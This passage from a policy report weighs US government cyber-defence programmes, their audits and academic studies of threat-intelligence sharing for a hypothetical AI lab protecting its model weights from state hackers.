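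One of the examples closely resembles Larkfield's situation. CISA's tools detected malware, and analysts discovered that an attacker was copying data out and downloading more hacking tools. Within a few hours of the attacker's first access, CISA sent the company a report on what data had been exposed, and the company isolated the infected machines that evening. This is CISA's own account of an unnamed company, so it shows a good result but not how often the programme achieves one.

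At full speed, an intruder could copy out Larkfield's terabyte in a little over two hours, possibly before such a report arrived. However, an intruder usually needs time to find the weights, and that search creates traffic too. A sensor on the right part of the network could also record the weights moving from their usual server to a machine that had never requested them. The slow, 30-day theft would give CISA a much better chance of warning Larkfield in time. If Larkfield cut the connection after six hours, less than 1 per cent of the terabyte would have left.

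CyberSentry would also reveal much more of Larkfield's ordinary work. Internal traffic shows which teams use which servers and roughly when a large training run starts, even if it is encrypted. If it is unencrypted, its content is visible too. CISA's equipment had to read login details to spot them crossing the network in readable form. If Larkfield moved its weights between machines unencrypted, and the sensor kept complete copies of the traffic, CISA would hold pieces of the model.

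CISA's factsheet does not state whether the agency keeps complete traffic or only summaries, how long it keeps either, or how a company can end the arrangement. Larkfield would have to settle these points in its agreement with CISA. It should also ask who counts as a CISA analyst. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also reviewed the data until its contract lapsed in July 2025.

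The CyberSentry law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§665i Cybersentry Program*, limits the program to companies with industrial control systems, so Larkfield might qualify only through the power and cooling controls of a large data centre. The law also does not give CISA access to information that public communications and computing services are legally barred from disclosing, which could matter for a lab that stores customers' conversations.

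CyberSentry still appears to be running. In 2025, CyberScoop quoted a senior CISA official calling it "fully operational", and its legal authority lasts until December 27, 2028.

### Responders who copy logs, memory and disks

Incident responders bring their equipment after a break-in and remove it when they finish. They can collect disk images, logs and memory captures from each machine. Logs record events, such as which account opened which file. A memory capture is a copy of the data the machine is working on at that moment, which would be lost if the machine lost power.

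Encryption protects a disk image well if the key is stored elsewhere, as in Larkfield's job for the Army, but it protects a memory capture much less. A computer must decrypt data to use it, so a running machine's memory often contains both readable data and the keys. A running model is mostly in the memory of specialised AI chips, which an ordinary capture may miss. But parts of the weights can be in main memory on their way to those chips, and the key to the stored file may be there too.

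This makes responders the most useful of the four for finding out what the intruder took, though usually too late to prevent the theft. In Larkfield's case, the logs might show that an engineer's account opened the weights file at 1:40 a.m. A disk image might contain the compressed archive the intruder prepared to send. If the intruder's program is still running, its memory may hold the key to the encrypted connection. With that key and a recording of the traffic, responders could prove exactly what left the network. Responders can't do any of this if the intruder erased the logs and archive, or if someone at Larkfield switched the machine off.

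The same material can contain research notes, source code, passwords, private messages and customers' questions to the model. CISA staff, FBI agents and any private specialists Larkfield has approved could read it. Larkfield can end a voluntary visit by asking the responders to leave, but it can't recall the copies they have made, so it should agree on a date for returning or deleting them before any copying starts. The FBI may need to keep evidence until a prosecution is over, which can take years, and it may never be able to arrest hackers who work for a foreign state.

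CISA and the FBI still offer incident responders in 2026. Unlike the other three kinds of help, incident response doesn't require a company to be a defence supplier, find an accredited provider or run industrial machinery.

### How a lab can show an agency less

Larkfield can reduce what officials see in several ways, but each one makes some attacks harder to detect.

| Arrangement | What the agency no longer sees | What Larkfield gives up |
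|---|---|---|
| Larkfield runs the sensor and loads it with government indicators | All traffic, apart from any matches Larkfield reports | Indicators too secret to release, and comparison with other victims |
| The sensor sits outside the network that holds the weights | Traffic between the machines inside | Signs of an intruder searching for the weights, and the identity of the machine that sent them |
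| Larkfield's staff operate the machines while responders tell them what to look for | Files that nobody needed to open | Speed, and reliable evidence if one of those staff is the thief |
| Larkfield replaces names in its logs with codes | Who works on which project | Clues in the names, such as an account that imitates a colleague's |
| The agency deletes its records after 30 days | Older activity | Evidence of intruders who entered earlier |

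The first arrangement is easy to start. CISA's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Shared Services Program* (2025) lists free tools that anyone may download, including Malcolm, which analyses network traffic, and LME, which collects logs. ICBA's *CISA Issues Tool for Detecting Threat Activity* (2021) reported that CISA had also released a free program that searches for traces of the SolarWinds attack. Larkfield could run any of these without giving officials access to its network. But CISA's analysts could not then search Larkfield's data together with other companies' data, as they did for many companies after SolarWinds.

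A sensor outside the weights network can detect the theft of the terabyte almost as well as one inside, because the data has to cross the network's boundary, where the sensor can measure it. Larkfield can measure and limit outgoing data without government help. If it allows the weights network to send out only 10 gigabytes a day, the theft takes 100 days instead of two hours. The agency can help by recognizing when a small, ordinary-looking transfer is going to a server that a foreign intelligence service uses.

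Deletion dates are harder to set well. Investigators often learn of an attacker's address months after its first use and search old records for it. The agency could not do this if it had to delete its records after 30 days, but Larkfield could keep its own for two years and search them whenever the agency sent a new indicator. This would preserve most of the benefit of longer retention, unless the intruder got into Larkfield's archive and deleted the evidence. To prevent that, Larkfield could store the archive on a system where nobody, including its own administrators, can alter old entries.

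The codes in the logs should stay the same from day to day, so that an analyst can still see that "employee 418" suddenly began opening files at night and can ask Larkfield for that person's name.

### When the agency itself is hacked

Anything Larkfield gives an agency is also available to someone who breaks into the agency. In January 2024 an intruder got into CISA through flaws in Ivanti software, which lets staff connect to a network from outside. CISA had sent federal agencies an emergency order about the flaws days earlier. CISA later confirmed that the breach affected two systems, which it had taken offline.

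The news site The Record identified the two systems as the Infrastructure Protection Gateway and the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Infrastructure Protection Gateway* (2018) describes the gateway as a web portal for collecting, analysing and sharing information about critical infrastructure. The assessment tool held information chemical plants had submitted under a compulsory security programme, including their security plans, assessments of their weak points and personal details of people they wanted checked for links to terrorism. In June 2024, CISA warned the plants that the intruder might have had access to this information. CISA found no evidence that anyone had copied it, and said the data was encrypted and the intruder could not access the keys.

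The break-in shows that an agency's security expertise doesn't reliably protect what companies send it. Neither breached system was a sensor system, so the case doesn't show that CyberSentry's data is easy to steal. The legal authority for the chemical programme had expired in July 2023, about six months before the break-in, but the agency still held the submissions. A lab should therefore ask for a deletion date that applies even if the programme ends.

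Larkfield's sensor records and test results would be valuable to a spy service even without the weights, because they would show where the weights are and how they are defended. If the agency held similar records from several labs, one break-in there could expose them all.

A government sensor could also give an attacker a way in. If CISA can update the device remotely, someone who takes over CISA's control system might be able to do the same. Larkfield can reduce this risk by sending the device a copy of the traffic over a link that physically carries data in only one direction, so the device can't send anything back into the network. The device then couldn't block an attack, but CyberSentry relies on people to respond anyway.

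### Uses that no design document would list

The agencies and their suppliers wrote these service descriptions, which cover only the uses they intended and were willing to publish. If an NSA analyst searched Larkfield's domain lookups to find out which foreign company it was negotiating with, the descriptions would not mention that search, whether or not the rules allowed it.

Some of the checks are internal. For ECS, DHS relied on quarterly reviews by its own compliance and privacy staff. For CyberSentry, Congress required CISA's privacy officer to report to two congressional committees on whether the programme complied with privacy law, but did not require CISA to publish the report.

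The government might also learn about Larkfield through its suppliers. NSA's *Collaborative Partnerships* describes exchanges of threat intelligence with unnamed cloud companies, internet providers and security firms under non-disclosure agreements. If hackers attack Larkfield through its cloud provider, the provider may tell the NSA about the attack even if Larkfield has declined all government help. The public description doesn't specify how much information about the customer such a report would include.

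Larkfield can at least measure how much data leaves its building. If a government sensor normally sends out 200 megabytes a day and one night sends 50 gigabytes, Larkfield can disconnect it and ask why, even if it can't read the encrypted contents. Once the data reaches the agency, Larkfield can't similarly check who searches it, and would depend on an auditor, a court or a whistleblower to find out.

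## What audits and participation figures show about the programmes

Auditors have examined several of these programmes, mostly to find out who takes part, whether the agencies follow the law and whether companies can use the information they get. Inspectors general, who each audit their own department, did much of this work, and the GAO did the rest for Congress. Their reports contain many counts of members and messages. Few counts of attacks prevented exist, and the most informative comes from a 2011 trial.

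### A trial with secret NSA data

In 2011 the Defense Department tested whether the NSA's secret knowledge of hackers could protect defence contractors without the NSA watching their networks. According to EPIC, a privacy group, the NSA gave AT&T, Verizon and CenturyLink its "signatures", patterns that identify malicious code or suspicious network behaviour. The three internet providers used the signatures to filter the traffic of 17 contractors, quarantining malicious emails and diverting connections headed for malicious sites.

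That August, about halfway through the planned 90 days, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn said the pilot had already stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to the Department of Defense's *Sharing Intelligence Helps Contractors Strengthen Cyber Defenses* (2011). The final results were less impressive. ExecutiveGov, relaying a Washington Post report, said the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, only two of them through NSA data that the companies lacked. Lynn may have been counting something else, such as individual emails, but blocking an email adds protection only if the company's own filter would have missed it.

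Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the pilot for the Defense Department, which gave the study to Congress but did not publish it. The Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds* reports that the early signatures were "stale when deployed", and that in many cases the pilot stopped only threats the companies could have blocked themselves. The study also found that the internet providers could be trusted with the NSA's data and that the government did not need to monitor private networks directly. The evaluators thought companies with less mature defences had the most to gain.

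The NSA's data could be more valuable to an AI lab than its two extra detections out of 52, under 4 per cent, suggest. The count gives a routine phishing email the same weight as a spy operation, and if the two extra detections were of spies, they could have mattered more than the other 50 together. The count also leaves out any attack that got past both the NSA's signatures and the companies' own.

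Nextgov's *Pentagon cyber-threat sharing program lost participants* (2012) reported that five of the 17 companies left during the trial to spend the money on other priorities, and that one of the internet providers left at the end. Four of the five companies were considering rejoining a version that would send them the signatures directly, so they seem to have wanted the data without a middleman. Defense Daily's *Cyber Command Chief Says DIB Pilot Has Taught DoD* reported that the head of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, admitted early faults and said the Defense Department had learned from them.

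### The end of the classified feed

The pilot grew into Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS), CISA's classified feed, which had only about 15 customers in October 2022, according to GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023). CISA officials said they had stopped supplying new classified indicators during the COVID-19 pandemic and planned to retire the service without a replacement, partly because so few customers had joined.

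CISA shut ECS down in December 2023. The date appears in the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), along with the agency's reason. CISA had decided that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than "any assumed successes warranted". The word "assumed" suggests that it had no firm count of the successes. CISA shared 13,163 classified indicators with outside organisations in 2020, 2,315 in 2023 and none in 2024. (It is unclear how the 2023 figure fits with the officials' statement that new ones had stopped. Perhaps they were old.)

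CISA closed ECS after concluding that it cost too much for the customers it had. The closure is bad news for a lab like Larkfield, which the service would have suited well. None of the figures measure how valuable ECS would have been to a company that foreign intelligence services were actively trying to steal from.

Company staff can still receive classified information in person. The Department of Homeland Security maintained 1,991 active security clearances for private-sector staff in 2024, and CISA told the GAO in 2025 that it holds monthly classified briefings for critical infrastructure companies. If Larkfield sent a cleared employee to one, she might learn which hackers to worry about, but she couldn't load a classified indicator into Larkfield's ordinary security software, a step ECS had automated.

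### Automated Indicator Sharing after 2020

CISA's unclassified feed, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), has a much longer audit record. The inspector general compiled these figures from CISA's data, and the indicator totals include defensive measures.

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
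| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

From 2020 to 2022, the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators by 93 per cent. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report* described a 2024 audit in which the inspector general investigated both declines.

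Most of the drop in indicators came from a single federal agency, which the audit did not name. It had supplied about nine million indicators, then stopped, citing unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system into AIS. The inspector general partly attributed the loss of participants to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping them. One major organisation found out about AIS only through its own research. CISA also paused its efforts to promote AIS in May 2022 and never explained why. The auditors tried to interview CISA's senior leaders about the pause but were unable to.

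The pause can't explain most of the loss, because the number of participants had already dropped to 150 in 2021. Federal agencies left too, even though the White House had told them in a memorandum to take part. Some agencies may have switched to an indirect feed through a shared service, which wouldn't show up in these numbers. Companies can also get AIS data through an industry group or a commercial security product, so more organisations receive it than the 87 outside participants counted in 2024.

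Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one private cybersecurity platform, which joined that March and supplied 89 per cent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 per cent of those in the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the yearly total probably counts the same ones twice. Without that platform, the public collection, which a lab would receive, would have held roughly 545,000 indicators, compared with about 514,000 the year before.

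Most participants have also received data without sending any. Defense One's *Only 6 Non-Federal Groups Are Sharing Cyber Threat Data with DHS* (2018) reported that about 190 organisations outside the federal government were receiving data, but only six were sending it. The 2015 information-sharing law gives companies legal protection when they share data, but it doesn't give them a reason to do the work.

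Participants also complained about the quality of the data. For the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), auditors interviewed eight participants about 2019 and 2020. The participants generally found that the indicators came with too little context to act on. Some were false alarms, including addresses that turned out to be harmless. Suppose AIS sends Larkfield an internet address marked as malicious, and Larkfield finds that one of its servers contacted that address yesterday. The address might belong to a foreign intelligence service, or to a cloud server that a criminal rented two years ago and a weather website rents now. Unless the indicator shows who used the address and when, Larkfield's analysts have to work it out themselves.

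CISA could not show the auditors how many indicators it had shared in those two years. It had shut down the dashboard that produced the totals because of a staff shortage, and it gave the auditors two conflicting diagrams of the system. The inspector general therefore could not validate the peak of 12 million in 2020.

CISA upgraded AIS in March 2022, adding fields for context and a score for how far CISA could corroborate an indicator. The inspector general asked 135 participants about the upgraded system. Ten replied, and those interviewed called it useful and effective. Their answers are only mildly encouraging, because participants who reply to an auditor are probably the ones who still use the feed.

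Other reviews were more favourable. The GAO noted in 2025 that the intelligence community's inspector general had found agencies complying with the 2015 law and sharing information in a timely and adequate way. Such a review tests whether agencies followed the rules, so an agency can satisfy the auditors by passing on an indicator within minutes, even if the attacker abandoned the address months ago.

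### Late warnings and hidden names

For its 2023 report, the GAO asked 14 federal agencies and seven outside bodies, mainly industry councils and sharing groups, what helps and hinders the sharing of threat information. Thirteen of the 21 named restrictions on classified or sensitive material as an obstacle, and a partly different thirteen named a shortage of money and staff. Ten complained of delays, and nine of information that was too vague to use. These counts measure how common a complaint is, not how much damage the problem does. Twenty of the 21 said that strong relationships help.

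Some warnings took weeks or months to arrive. One industry council told the GAO that the FBI warned it in March 2022 about attacks on election officials that had taken place the previous October. Health officials said that CISA and the FBI could take weeks to tell them about an incident in their sector. After the SolarWinds attack of late 2020, an intelligence official told the GAO that sharing among police, companies and intelligence agencies was slow because each worked at a different level of secrecy, according to FedScoop's *Federal agencies struggled to share information in SolarWinds aftermath, GAO finds*. A warning that takes weeks would come too late to stop an intruder who needs two hours to copy a terabyte, but it could still help against one who spends months looking for the weights.

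US intelligence agencies can hide the names of American companies in their reports to protect privacy, and the Transportation Security Administration said transport officials had trouble getting those names revealed. They could read that hackers had targeted a company in their sector without learning which company to warn. Similarly, if the NSA intercepts a plan to hack Larkfield, an official at another agency may receive a report about "a US company" and have to request the name. The NSA could still warn Larkfield directly or ask the FBI to do so, but a warning that depends on a third agency could stall.

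None of the seven outside bodies was an AI company, but one of their complaints would apply to most labs. The complaint was that American companies with operations abroad can't always get restricted information, even when it isn't classified.

CISA set up the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 partly to avoid these delays, by having companies and agencies plan and respond together. A year later, its director credited it with helping to contain Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But some participants told Politico that the collaborative was badly managed, slow to act on their tips and short of technical experts. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, found bureaucratic obstacles that could confuse members and hamper sharing (Livesay, 2024, *Institute for Security and Technology offers steps to enhance CISA collaboration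 hub*).

CISA then asked its own Cybersecurity Advisory Committee how to improve the collaborative's focus and investment, and the committee responded with *Optimizing CISA’s Cyber Operational Collaboration Platform* (2024). This was advice to the director, which is a weaker check than an audit. The praise and complaints also came mostly from people with a stake in the collaborative, so it is hard to tell how well it works.

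The public record covers CISA much better than the agencies that NSPM-11 assigned to help AI labs. The DoD Office of Inspector General reviewed the Defense Department's sharing in 2018 and urged the department to document the obstacles to it. The public version of the review omits the recommendations to the directors of the NSA and DC3.

### Who signs up

Enrolment varies enormously between programmes.

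| Programme | Organisations enrolled | What joining requires or required |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Indicator Sharing | 87 outside the federal government in 2024 | Signing an agreement, connecting a server and sorting the data |
| Enhanced Cybersecurity Services | About 15 in October 2022 | Paying an accredited provider |
| Energy Department's risk-sharing programme | 68 in June 2022, out of more than 3,000 eligible | Placing a sensor on the network |
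| Defense Department's voluntary programme | More than 1,000 in 2023 | Holding covered defence information and signing an agreement |
| NSA's free services | 1,000 | Having defence work and signing up |

The two big programmes serve companies that already deal with the Defense Department, and the NSA does much of the work for its clients. The small ones asked companies to pay, install something or handle a large stream of data. Low enrolment shows that most eligible companies judged the benefit too small for the trouble, or never considered it. A programme with few members may still be useful to them, and 68 large energy companies could supply energy to a lot of people.

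The NSA's results are among the best on record. Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program* reported that the agency's security tests had identified 50,000 vulnerabilities at 200 contractors, an average of 250 each. The NSA developed the tests with Horizon3.ai, which sells automated hacking tests, and piloted them in 2023.

The contractors were easy to improve, however, because they had outsourced their IT, employed few specialists and knew little about good security. At a conference in August 2025, Bailey Bickley, who runs the NSA's work on protecting defence suppliers, showed a photo of a small, cluttered office to illustrate a typical contractor. About 80 per cent of contractors are relatively small, according to Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers* (2025).

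The NSA's clients include AI companies whose models the Defense Department is adopting, but a leading lab has a professional security team and can hire a testing company itself. If Larkfield took the same test, it would probably learn of far fewer than 250 weaknesses it didn't already know about. The Carnegie Mellon evaluation also found that weaker defenders gained most. A strong defender needs an agency for knowledge that nobody sells, like the NSA data behind the two extra detections in 2011, and a count of vulnerabilities doesn't measure that.

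### Counting the harm prevented

The numbers of partners, messages and scans measure a programme's activity. The NSA, for example, reported hundreds of industry partnerships in 2022 and estimated its reach in the billions, but a lab cannot tell from these figures whether any partner avoided a theft.

A count of blocked connections can overstate the harm prevented, because malware on one infected laptop may try to reach its controller again and again. SecurityWeek reported an NSA count of 10 billion. At one attempt a minute, a single laptop produces more than 500,000 blocked connections a year, so about 19,000 laptops would produce 10 billion. The laptops also remain infected until someone cleans them, and some of the malware may have other ways out of the network.

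A vulnerability count comes a little closer to measuring harm prevented, because an attacker can't use a vulnerability that the company has fixed. But estimating that harm would require knowing how many vulnerabilities the companies fixed and how many of those an attacker would otherwise have used, and the second number is nearly impossible to know.

The GAO's report comes closest to showing a direct benefit in its account of Hive, a criminal ransomware gang that had targeted more than 1,500 victims. In July 2022 the FBI infiltrated the gang and took the keys to the files it had encrypted. The FBI offered the keys to the victims, who could then recover their files without paying a ransom. There is no equivalent remedy for stolen model weights, because no key can delete the thief's copy.

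The GAO wanted the White House's cyber office to set outcome measures for its plans to improve information sharing. The office replied that no validated measures existed and that developing them would probably take years of research. The GAO thought this too pessimistic and suggested counting the alerts that agencies write from companies' incident reports, then surveying the recipients about what changed on their networks. The alert count would only measure activity. The survey would be more useful, though a company often can't tell whether an attack failed because of an alert or because the attacker lost interest. By December 2024 the office was working on outcome measures, but the GAO still listed its recommendation as open.

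Larkfield could repeat the test from the 2011 pilot on its own network without waiting for them. For each real attack, it would record whether a government indicator caught it and whether any indicator it had bought would have caught it too. If the government feed caught two attacks in a year that everything else missed, Larkfield would have good reason to keep it. A year without any would be harder to interpret, because serious attempts by a state may be rare and there may have been none for the feed to catch.

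## Whether shared threat intelligence stops intrusions: measurement studies

A government warning can stop an intrusion that Larkfield would otherwise have missed only if the agency knows something about the attack, the information reaches Larkfield in time, and somebody there acts on it. Academic researchers have studied each of these steps. They used public and commercial sources, not classified briefings, and seldom studied state attackers, so their results are only a rough guide to what the NSA or FBI could do for a lab.

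### How much of the threat a feed contains

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints. In four of the six categories of threat, more than 97 per cent of the addresses appeared in only one feed. If the suppliers had all been watching the same attackers thoroughly, they would have listed many of the same addresses.

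To estimate how much scanning the feeds missed, the researchers compared them with records from a network telescope, a block of 16 million internet addresses with almost no machines behind them. Few computers have a reason to contact such addresses, so one that tries 25 of them within five minutes is probably scanning the internet for vulnerable machines. The telescope recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses in three months. All nine scanning feeds together listed less than 2 per cent of them, and only about 10 per cent of the heaviest scanners. This is a harsh test, because much scanning is background noise that nobody bothers to list. But scanners are also easy to notice, and an attacker who contacts only Larkfield would leave other organisations much less to report.

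That study couldn't include the most expensive feeds. For *A different cup of TI?* (2020), Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues got access to two of them when one researcher became an intern at an organisation that subscribed to both. Such services cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. The two providers claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, yet on average only 2.5 to 4.0 per cent of their indicators for those groups overlapped, depending on the type of indicator.

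If two providers had each independently found a random half of a group's servers, a third of the servers on their combined list would appear on both lists. By the same assumptions, an overlap of 4 per cent would mean that each had found about 8 per cent of the servers. The true coverage could be higher, because the providers have different customers and may see different operations by the same group. Each provider might then know a lot about attacks on its own customers but little about attacks on anyone else.

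That possibility matters to Larkfield because its most useful source may be another AI lab that the same group has attacked. Li and colleagues found that companies sharing data through Facebook's exchange reported many threats before the telescope or the big malware databases recorded them, perhaps because those threats were aimed at Facebook and its partners. A security manager at an oil and gas company told Bouwman's team that companies in the same sector often passed on information before the paid providers did. An agency in touch with several labs could pass this kind of information between them, or the labs could share it directly.

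More recent studies have examined free sources. The system in *TIBlender* (2026) extracts indicators from social media posts. It found 1,126 indicators and software flaws that also appeared in six public feeds, 18.7 per cent of them before the feeds did. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) ranks public sources and puts research published by security companies first. Excluding that research, the top source was US-CERT, a federal warning service that is now part of CISA. Larkfield can read US-CERT's alerts without a government partnership.

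### What happened when 4,000 volunteers shared

One possible remedy for low coverage is to get more people to share. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition tried this in spring 2020. More than 4,000 volunteers joined to collect information about attacks that exploited the pandemic, and the coalition published a free list of malicious domains. For *Helping hands* (2022), Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined the coalition and tracked the list.

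Only 47 of the 738 people in the coalition's main sharing group submitted indicators, and ten of those 47 made 90 per cent of the contributions. Most of the published list came from security companies.

The organisers also had to keep harmless websites off the list. They accepted a domain automatically if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with dozens of security products, already flagged it as malicious. Only about 5 per cent of the domains from the sharing group made it onto the list. The rule prevented false alarms, but it also kept out new threats that the scanners did not yet detect, which were the reason for starting the coalition.

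Existing defences had acted against 58.4 per cent of the listed domains before the coalition listed them, but against only 25.1 per cent of those related to the pandemic. The coalition therefore contributed more where the threat was new and specific, although pandemic-related domains made up less than 3 per cent of its list. An agency could make the same mistake with AI labs by releasing an indicator only after several commercial products had confirmed it, in which case Larkfield would learn little that it couldn't buy.

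### Why addresses age faster than methods

An attacker can rent a new server in minutes, and a new domain name costs a few dollars. Changing a single byte of a malicious program gives the file a new fingerprint. An attacker who suspects that defenders have noticed can therefore easily replace all these traces.

Attackers often stop using a malicious domain within a day. *MANTIS* (2025) cites earlier findings that about 60 per cent of malicious domains operate for just one day. When Bouwman's team visited 250 domains within four hours of their appearance on the coalition's list, 71 per cent were already unavailable.

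Suppliers are often much slower. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) covers about six million distinct records that ten public sources shared over nine years. Of the malicious web links, 72 per cent appeared in these sources no later than on VirusTotal, but file fingerprints took much longer. One source took 96 days to share the fingerprint of the original sample of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017. Another took 109 days, and the other eight never shared it. The two expensive providers in the 2020 study were also slow. When both listed the same indicator, the second did so more than a month after the first on average, though this comparison covers only 44 indicators.

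Defenders may also be slow to detect a malicious domain. In *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026), which covers 1.5 million domains, the median time between an attacker registering a domain and its first detection was 60 days. Some of those domains probably sat unused for weeks, so this doesn't mean that attackers typically had 60 days of undetected use.

Suppose attackers abandon half of their addresses every week. An address that reaches Larkfield after one day has a 91 per cent chance of still being in use, but after 30 days the chance is 5 per cent. An address that old probably won't stop the next intrusion, though it can still help Larkfield find a past one in its logs.

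Some indicators stay on lists for a long time. When Li and colleagues compared feeds from 2016 and 2018, three lists of malware servers still had over 40 per cent of their entries in common with the earlier lists. The servers may still have been active, or nobody may have removed the outdated entries. The second explanation is at least plausible, because one of the three lists kept more than 99 per cent of its entries throughout the eight months of the later measurement.

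Methods of attack last longer because they are harder to replace. Suppose a group steals an engineer's login, searches for the weights, packs them into an archive and uploads it slowly to a cloud account. The group can change the cloud account in an afternoon, but to change the whole approach it may have to write new tools, retrain its staff and test everything again. If Larkfield raises an alarm whenever an account reads the weights in bulk for the first time, the alarm works whichever server the thief has rented. Jin and colleagues point to two ransomware programs, Locky and WannaCry, that appeared almost a year apart but shared some methods, such as using the Tor anonymity network to communicate with their operators. They argue that knowledge of Locky could have helped defenders prepare for WannaCry.

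Organisations nevertheless mostly share the short-lived traces. According to *What's wrong with Cyber Threat Intelligence*, a researcher's 2020 blog post, this is partly because a complete method is hard to describe in a form that software can use. Of the 3.8 million indicators that Jin and colleagues collected in the older version of the standard format, only 0.09 per cent included a rule for detecting an attack.

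Methods are also imperfect evidence, because different groups and ordinary employees use the same ones. An engineer moving a model to a new data centre reads the weights in bulk, as an attacker stealing them would. Analysts can look for a combination of methods that only one group uses, but *Kitten or Panda?* (2025) notes that the more methods they need to see, the more likely they are to leave an attack unattributed.

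AI makes fingerprints even less useful. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (2026) describes how language models can write many versions of a malicious program that look different but behave alike. It also cites a report that APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence, has used AI-generated malware in an active campaign. If an attacker can generate a new version for every victim, a fingerprint taken from one victim won't match the file used against the next. A detection rule based on the program's behaviour could still work, but AI may eventually help attackers invent new methods quickly too, which would make those rules obsolete sooner.

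### Whether people act on a warning

A lab can receive good information and not act on it. Experiments on vulnerability notices give some idea of how often this happens. Researchers find websites or servers with a known weakness, warn only some of the owners, then compare how many in each group fixed the problem.

*Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (2021) reports that 52.0 per cent of owners who received a notice about a weakness fixed it, compared with 4.3 per cent of those who received none. When the notice also described how an attacker could exploit the weakness, the rate was 45.3 per cent. The notices worked, but about half of the recipients still didn't make the repair. The lower rate for the more detailed notices came mainly from one type of weakness, so it is only weak evidence against describing the attack.

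*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) reviews earlier experiments, which usually found that notices increased repairs. In some experiments, more than half of the emails bounced. The results suggest that recipients' trust in the sender may matter, so an agency that already knows a lab's security staff could have an advantage.

Notices sent through national authorities can get security problems fixed. For *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024), researchers notified owners of insecure domain settings through national cyber response teams. After three campaigns, owners had fixed 98 per cent of the vulnerable domains and 54 per cent of the vulnerable nameservers, the machines that answer domain lookups. Those figures include any owners who would have fixed the problem without a notice.

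Larkfield would probably respond more often than the average website owner because it has a security team and a lot to lose. But its team might have to search thousands of machines for an intruder, which is much harder than correcting one setting.

The team also has to decide which alarms to believe. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing in feeds of malicious addresses. If Larkfield blocked every listed address automatically, it could cut its engineers off from GitHub, where many programmers store their code. The 14 professionals whom Bouwman's team interviewed for the 2020 study cared much more about such false alarms than about attacks that a feed missed. One said that a paid source had negative value because it wasted analysts' time. Their preference for small, carefully checked feeds makes sense if analysts are scarce, but it could be a mistake for a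 lab that faces a few very capable attackers.

### A rough estimate of the benefit

A simple formula combines these steps:

**Added chance of stopping an intrusion = (1 − d) × c × e × a**

Here *d* is the chance that Larkfield detects the intrusion by itself in time to stop it, and *c* is the chance that the agency knows something relevant about an intrusion Larkfield would miss. The chance that the information arrives in time is *e*, and the chance that Larkfield acts on it effectively is *a*. The inputs below are illustrative, not measured.

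| | Routine indicator feed | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's own detection (*d*) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agency knows something relevant (*c*) | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Information arrives in time (*e*) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Larkfield acts on it (*a*) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Added chance of stopping the intrusion | 2.1 percentage points | 17.3 percentage points |

The feed raises Larkfield's chance of stopping the intrusion from 60 to 62.1 per cent. The specific warning, for example that a named group has obtained an engineer's password and plans to use it this week, raises the chance to 77.3 per cent. The higher value of *c* accounts for most of the difference.

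An agency can know a lot about hackers and still have a low *c*, because knowledge of attacks that Larkfield would catch anyway adds nothing. The formula fits the 2011 pilot, in which the NSA's data accounted for only two of 52 detections. It also explains why a weak defender gains more from the same information. But even a good security team may be a weak defender against a foreign intelligence service. If Larkfield's own chance of detecting such an attacker is only 0.2, the feed adds 4.2 percentage points and the specific warning 34.6.

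False alarms can easily cancel the feed's small benefit. If they distract Larkfield's analysts enough to lower their own detection rate from 60 to 57 per cent, the overall chance of stopping an intrusion falls to 59.3 per cent, slightly below the 60 per cent Larkfield would have without the feed.

The figure for the specific warning also optimistically assumes that the agency has good access to the group attacking Larkfield. If the agency has this access to only one of five groups that target the lab, and all five attack equally often, the average gain is about 3.5 percentage points. Attackers can also try again. At the rates in the table, ten independent attempts would have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one successful intrusion if Larkfield had no help, and a 92 per cent chance if it received specific warnings. Real attempts are not independent, though, and a warning that exposes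 a group's tools on the first attempt may help Larkfield stop several later ones.

None of these studies estimates *c* for classified briefings. It could be far higher than for a commercial feed, because the NSA can intercept an attacker's communications and doesn't have to wait for a victim to find traces. But secrecy could reduce *e* and *a* if officials take weeks to clear a warning for release, or if they remove the details Larkfield needs to act on it. An agency could estimate *c* and *e* without publishing any secrets. For each known intrusion that a lab failed to detect in time, the agency could search its own records for relevant information and check when it obtained that information. These estimates would omit intrusions that neither the lab nor the agency discovered, many of which may be the work of the most skilled state attackers.

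## Cases in which agencies helped companies against state intruders

Six campaigns by state hackers are public in enough detail to compare. For each, a lab would want to know who noticed first, what the agencies added and what access they got, whether anyone removed the intruder, and what people still dispute.

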